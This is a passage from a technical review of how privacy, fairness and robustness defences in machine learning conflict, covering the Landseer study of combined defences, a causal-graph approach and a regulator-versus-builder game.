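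Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived a theory of the effect for small image networks. Their upper bound on a group's loss contains a privacy term proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\gamma\,\Lambda\,\|u\|_2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\gamma$ is the group's share of the training data, $u$ is the feature that identifies the group, and $\Lambda$ measures how much of its gradient survives the shortening. If two groups differ only in size and one is a twelfth as large as the other, as in the digits experiment, its privacy term is twelve times as large. This is a limit on the loss and not a forecast, but the lower bound also gets worse as $\gamma$ shrinks. A common remedy is to train on public data first and use private data only for fine-tuning. Xu and Chen find that this helps less the more the features of the two datasets differ.

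*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes adjusting each group's contribution according to how much the shortening distorts its gradients. This requires the developer to know the groups in advance.

Fairness training can also weaken privacy. It often makes the model give small groups more weight, so it memorises their records more strongly. The evidence Cresswell cites is mixed, because making a model treat groups more alike can protect against standard membership inference, but attackers who take the group into account do better than before. Even checking for unfairness usually requires collecting sensitive information, such as each person's race or age.

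### Robustness and privacy

Adversarial training uses attacked versions of each training image, so each image can influence more of the network's behaviour. That makes it easier for an attacker to tell which images were used to train the network, an attack called membership inference. Cresswell cites a 2019 study in which Song and colleagues tested six common defences against adversarial examples. All six made membership inference more successful than it was against an undefended model.

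Private training can in turn make a network easier to fool. Xu and Chen's explanation is that the network picks up random features from the noise, which have nothing to do with the classes. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a linear classifier with $d$ weights. If each update takes a step of size $\eta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $T$ updates each weight has drifted by about $\eta\sigma\sqrt{T}$ in a random direction. An attacker who may change every pixel value by $\epsilon$ can make all these drifts add up, which moves the score by about

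$$0.8\,\epsilon\,\eta\,\sigma\,d\sqrt{T}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 44 times as far as random changes of the same size would move it. Xu and Chen derive an extra loss under attack for their networks that is also proportional to $\sigma d\sqrt{T}$. Cresswell gives a different but compatible reason, that DP-SGD slows training and leaves the decision boundary less smooth.

Combining adversarial training with DP-SGD also takes much more time and memory and complicates the privacy accounting. Adversarial training uses several altered versions of each image, while DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each record and has to count every use of that record towards the privacy parameter.

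### Robustness and fairness

Adversarial training can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes. The studies Cresswell cites for this include a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, who attribute the effect to some classes being harder than others.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier sees a single number. Values in the easy class follow a bell curve centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and values in the hard class follow one centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classes are equally common, and the classifier assigns everything above a threshold to the hard class. An attacker can move any value by up to 1. The table compares three thresholds, with error rates in per cent:

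| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | Easy class, no attack | Hard class, no attack | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | −0.34 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 25.5 | 25.1 | 25.3 |
| Accuracy under attack | 0.24 | 1.3 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 23.0 |
| Equal errors without an attack | −0.67 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 36.9 | 20.2 | 28.6 |

Preparing for the attack raises the threshold. The easy class is tightly packed, so a small increase corrects about twice as many errors on its attacked inputs as it adds on those of the hard class. The average error under attack falls by 2.3 points, but the gap between the classes' error rates on unaltered inputs grows from 7 points to 18. Equalising the error rates lowers the threshold and makes the classifier less robust. If both classes had the same spread, a threshold of zero would be best for all three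 purposes.

Cresswell also lists other problems that can arise in real networks, such as differences in how features are distributed across groups and biased representations learned in pretraining. Fairness training can in turn weaken robustness. He cites work by Tran and colleagues, who found that it can reduce the average distance between training examples and the decision boundary, which lets an attacker push more of them across it.

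### Running defences together

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs published defences in every workable combination. The team started with 35 papers. Eleven had no public code, four had code only for tabular data, and six had bugs that the team couldn't fix. Of the 14 defences that ran, the team added 11 to the system. All four tabular methods were fairness methods, including the threshold adjustment of Hardt, Price and Srebro. None of the combinations reported in detail involves fairness.

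Each defence acts at one of four stages: before training, during training, after training or in deployment. Landseer measures what changes when a defence is added to a combination. It ignores changes below 2% and classes those above 5% as severe. The evaluation covers more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image network.

Sharma and colleagues could compare their results with earlier work for 15 pairs of defences, of which eight conflicted and seven didn't. Adversarial training conflicted with all five defences it was paired with: differential privacy, backdoor removal, explanations, watermarking and fingerprinting (a test of whether someone has copied a model). Private training conflicted with fingerprinting and with a robustness defence added after training, but not with either of two defences against poisoned data. The lack of conflict with the poisoning defences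 is plausible, since private training limits the influence of every record, including poisoned ones.

Three of the conflicts contradicted earlier findings. Duddu and colleagues had predicted that fingerprinting would work with both adversarial and private training, and that explanations would work with adversarial training. They based the two fingerprinting predictions on a set of rules and ran no experiments on those pairs. Szyller and Asokan had tested both pairs and found no conflict, but they either reported only whether fingerprinting still worked, and not whether it harmed the other defence, or measured privacy differently. The studies also used partly different techniques and datasets, so the contradictions are weaker than they look.

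Whether two defences conflict can depend on the stage at which each is applied. Adversarial training conflicted with pruning the finished network to remove backdoors. Combining it instead with filtering outliers from the data before training improved both defences, by an amount Landseer classes as "severe". Fingerprinting conflicted with adversarial training but not with a robustness defence applied after training. In general, defences used before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations, but Landseer's definition of interference includes improvements as well as conflicts.

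Watermarking and outlier filtering both happen before training. Their order made no difference when no other defence followed, but filtering first gave better results when adversarial training or backdoor removal came later. One possible reason is that the watermark consists of training images with a small trigger, and a filter that runs second might discard some of them. This can't be the full explanation, because order would then probably matter without the later defences too.

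Adding fingerprinting or explanations to a combination of five defences greatly improved robust accuracy, though neither is meant to alter the network. Measurement noise seems a more likely cause than real protection.

The study covers one dataset and one small network. The team kept each defence's settings fixed, so better tuning might remove some of the conflicts. The team also set the privacy parameter to 50, which provides practically no privacy guarantee. The results for private training therefore show the effects of a little noise, and a parameter of 1 or 2 could produce more severe conflicts.

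### Would knowing the causes remove the conflicts?

Binkyte and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because each property requires a model to be stable under different changes. For example, a fair model's output shouldn't depend on a person's age, but an accurate model uses everything that age predicts. They say a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, can reduce the conflict by showing which influences to block and which to keep.

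Binkyte and colleagues illustrate this with 6,000 artificial hospital patients. The model predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. They consider age's effect on readmission through laboratory results legitimate, but its direct effect and its effect through insurance type unfair. Hospitals differ in their policies, which affect readmission, and in image artefacts, which don't.

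Adding noise to every variable reduced accuracy and still let an attacker infer a patient's insurance type, because laboratory results are correlated with it. A fairness penalty stopped the model from using insurance type but also reduced its use of the laboratory results. The causal model, which used only the laboratory results and the hospital, scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on data from more hospitals, performed best on a hospital that was in neither model's training data.

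The simulation's design determines much of this outcome. The causal model received the true graph and doesn't use insurance type as an input, so changing that variable can't affect its predictions, and its fairness score is automatically perfect. Its explainability score is also perfect by construction, as Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. Fairness and privacy both depend on insurance type in this simulation, so removing that variable improves both.

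The causal model ignores age and insurance, which influence readmission, so its high accuracy needs another explanation. The gain probably comes from the hospital variable, which only this model received. The others had only the artefacts, which are a noisy sign of the hospital. A fairer test would give every model the hospital variable.

The simulation also doesn't test the conflict Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found. Its privacy attack infers a hidden attribute and doesn't try to detect who was in the training data. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, whether or not its information is causally relevant, and a causal graph wouldn't give the network more 8s to learn from. The graph might still help indirectly. Binkyte and colleagues cite work by Tople and colleagues in which causal models resisted membership inference better and needed less noise for the same protection.

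Outside a simulation, someone has to work out the graph, and a wrong one can make the model stable in the wrong respects. Someone must also decide which influences are unfair, and that decision can't be made from data. Binkyte and colleagues accept both points and concede that some conflicts, including those caused by strong privacy, may be impossible to remove.

### Regulators and a builder as players

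In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) take the conflicts as given and ask who chooses the compromise. Their game has three players: a privacy regulator, a fairness regulator and a company that builds a model. The regulators announce the highest privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ and the largest gap $g$ between groups that they will accept. The company releases a model, the regulators measure its values $\hat{\varepsilon}$ and $\hat{g}$ and impose fines, and the cycle repeats.

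Each regulator loses only when the model exceeds its limit. The builder minimises

$$\text{error} + \lambda_p C_p \max(0, \hat{\varepsilon}-\varepsilon) + \lambda_f C_f \max(0, \hat{g}-g),$$

where the regulators choose the fines $C_p$ and $C_f$, and $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_f$ express how much the builder cares about them compared with accuracy. In the main example, a model classifies faces by gender, and $g$ is the largest difference between racial groups in the rate of a given prediction. Yaghini and colleagues estimated $\lambda_p$ at 0.01. With $C_p = 1.5$, exceeding the privacy limit by 1 therefore costs the builder as much as 1.5 percentage points of error.

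The simulation assumes that all the players know the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no property can improve without another getting worse. The players move along it and reach a correlated equilibrium, in which all follow a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it, much as drivers follow traffic lights.

When the regulators announced limits but no fines, the builder ended up breaking at least one limit in every game. One of these games used handwritten digits with few 8s and defined unfairness as the uneven loss of accuracy caused by private training. The builder weakened the privacy protection to gain accuracy, and the model became fairer than the regulator had required. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment would lead us to expect this, since less privacy noise means less harm to the rare class.

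Moving first was an advantage. On the gender task, the builder's model was 5 points more accurate when the builder moved first than when the regulators did, and the share of queries it answered was 5 points higher. The gap between groups was only 0.02 larger, but the privacy parameter was 4 higher. By this measure, the builder gained about 1.25 points of accuracy for each unit increase in the privacy parameter, which helps explain why a fine equivalent to 1.5 points was roughly enough to deter it.

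Regulators who don't know $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_f$ can start with low fines and adjust them. In one series of games, setting both fines at 1 left many models over the fairness limit by about 6 points. Raising both to 3 ended the fairness violations but made the privacy violations larger, so the privacy regulator had to raise its fine to 4.5. Very high fines may drive companies out of the market, and some backfired by producing slightly higher privacy parameters.

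The game depends on regulators being able to measure $\hat{\varepsilon}$, but an audit by attack gives only a lower bound. Yaghini and colleagues instead have the regulators train their own models on similar data. This can show how much privacy is achievable for the task but not what a particular company did, so a real regulator would probably need access to the training code and records. The players were also simulated. Each task has its own frontier, so fines that work for gender classification may be too weak or too harsh for age estimation.
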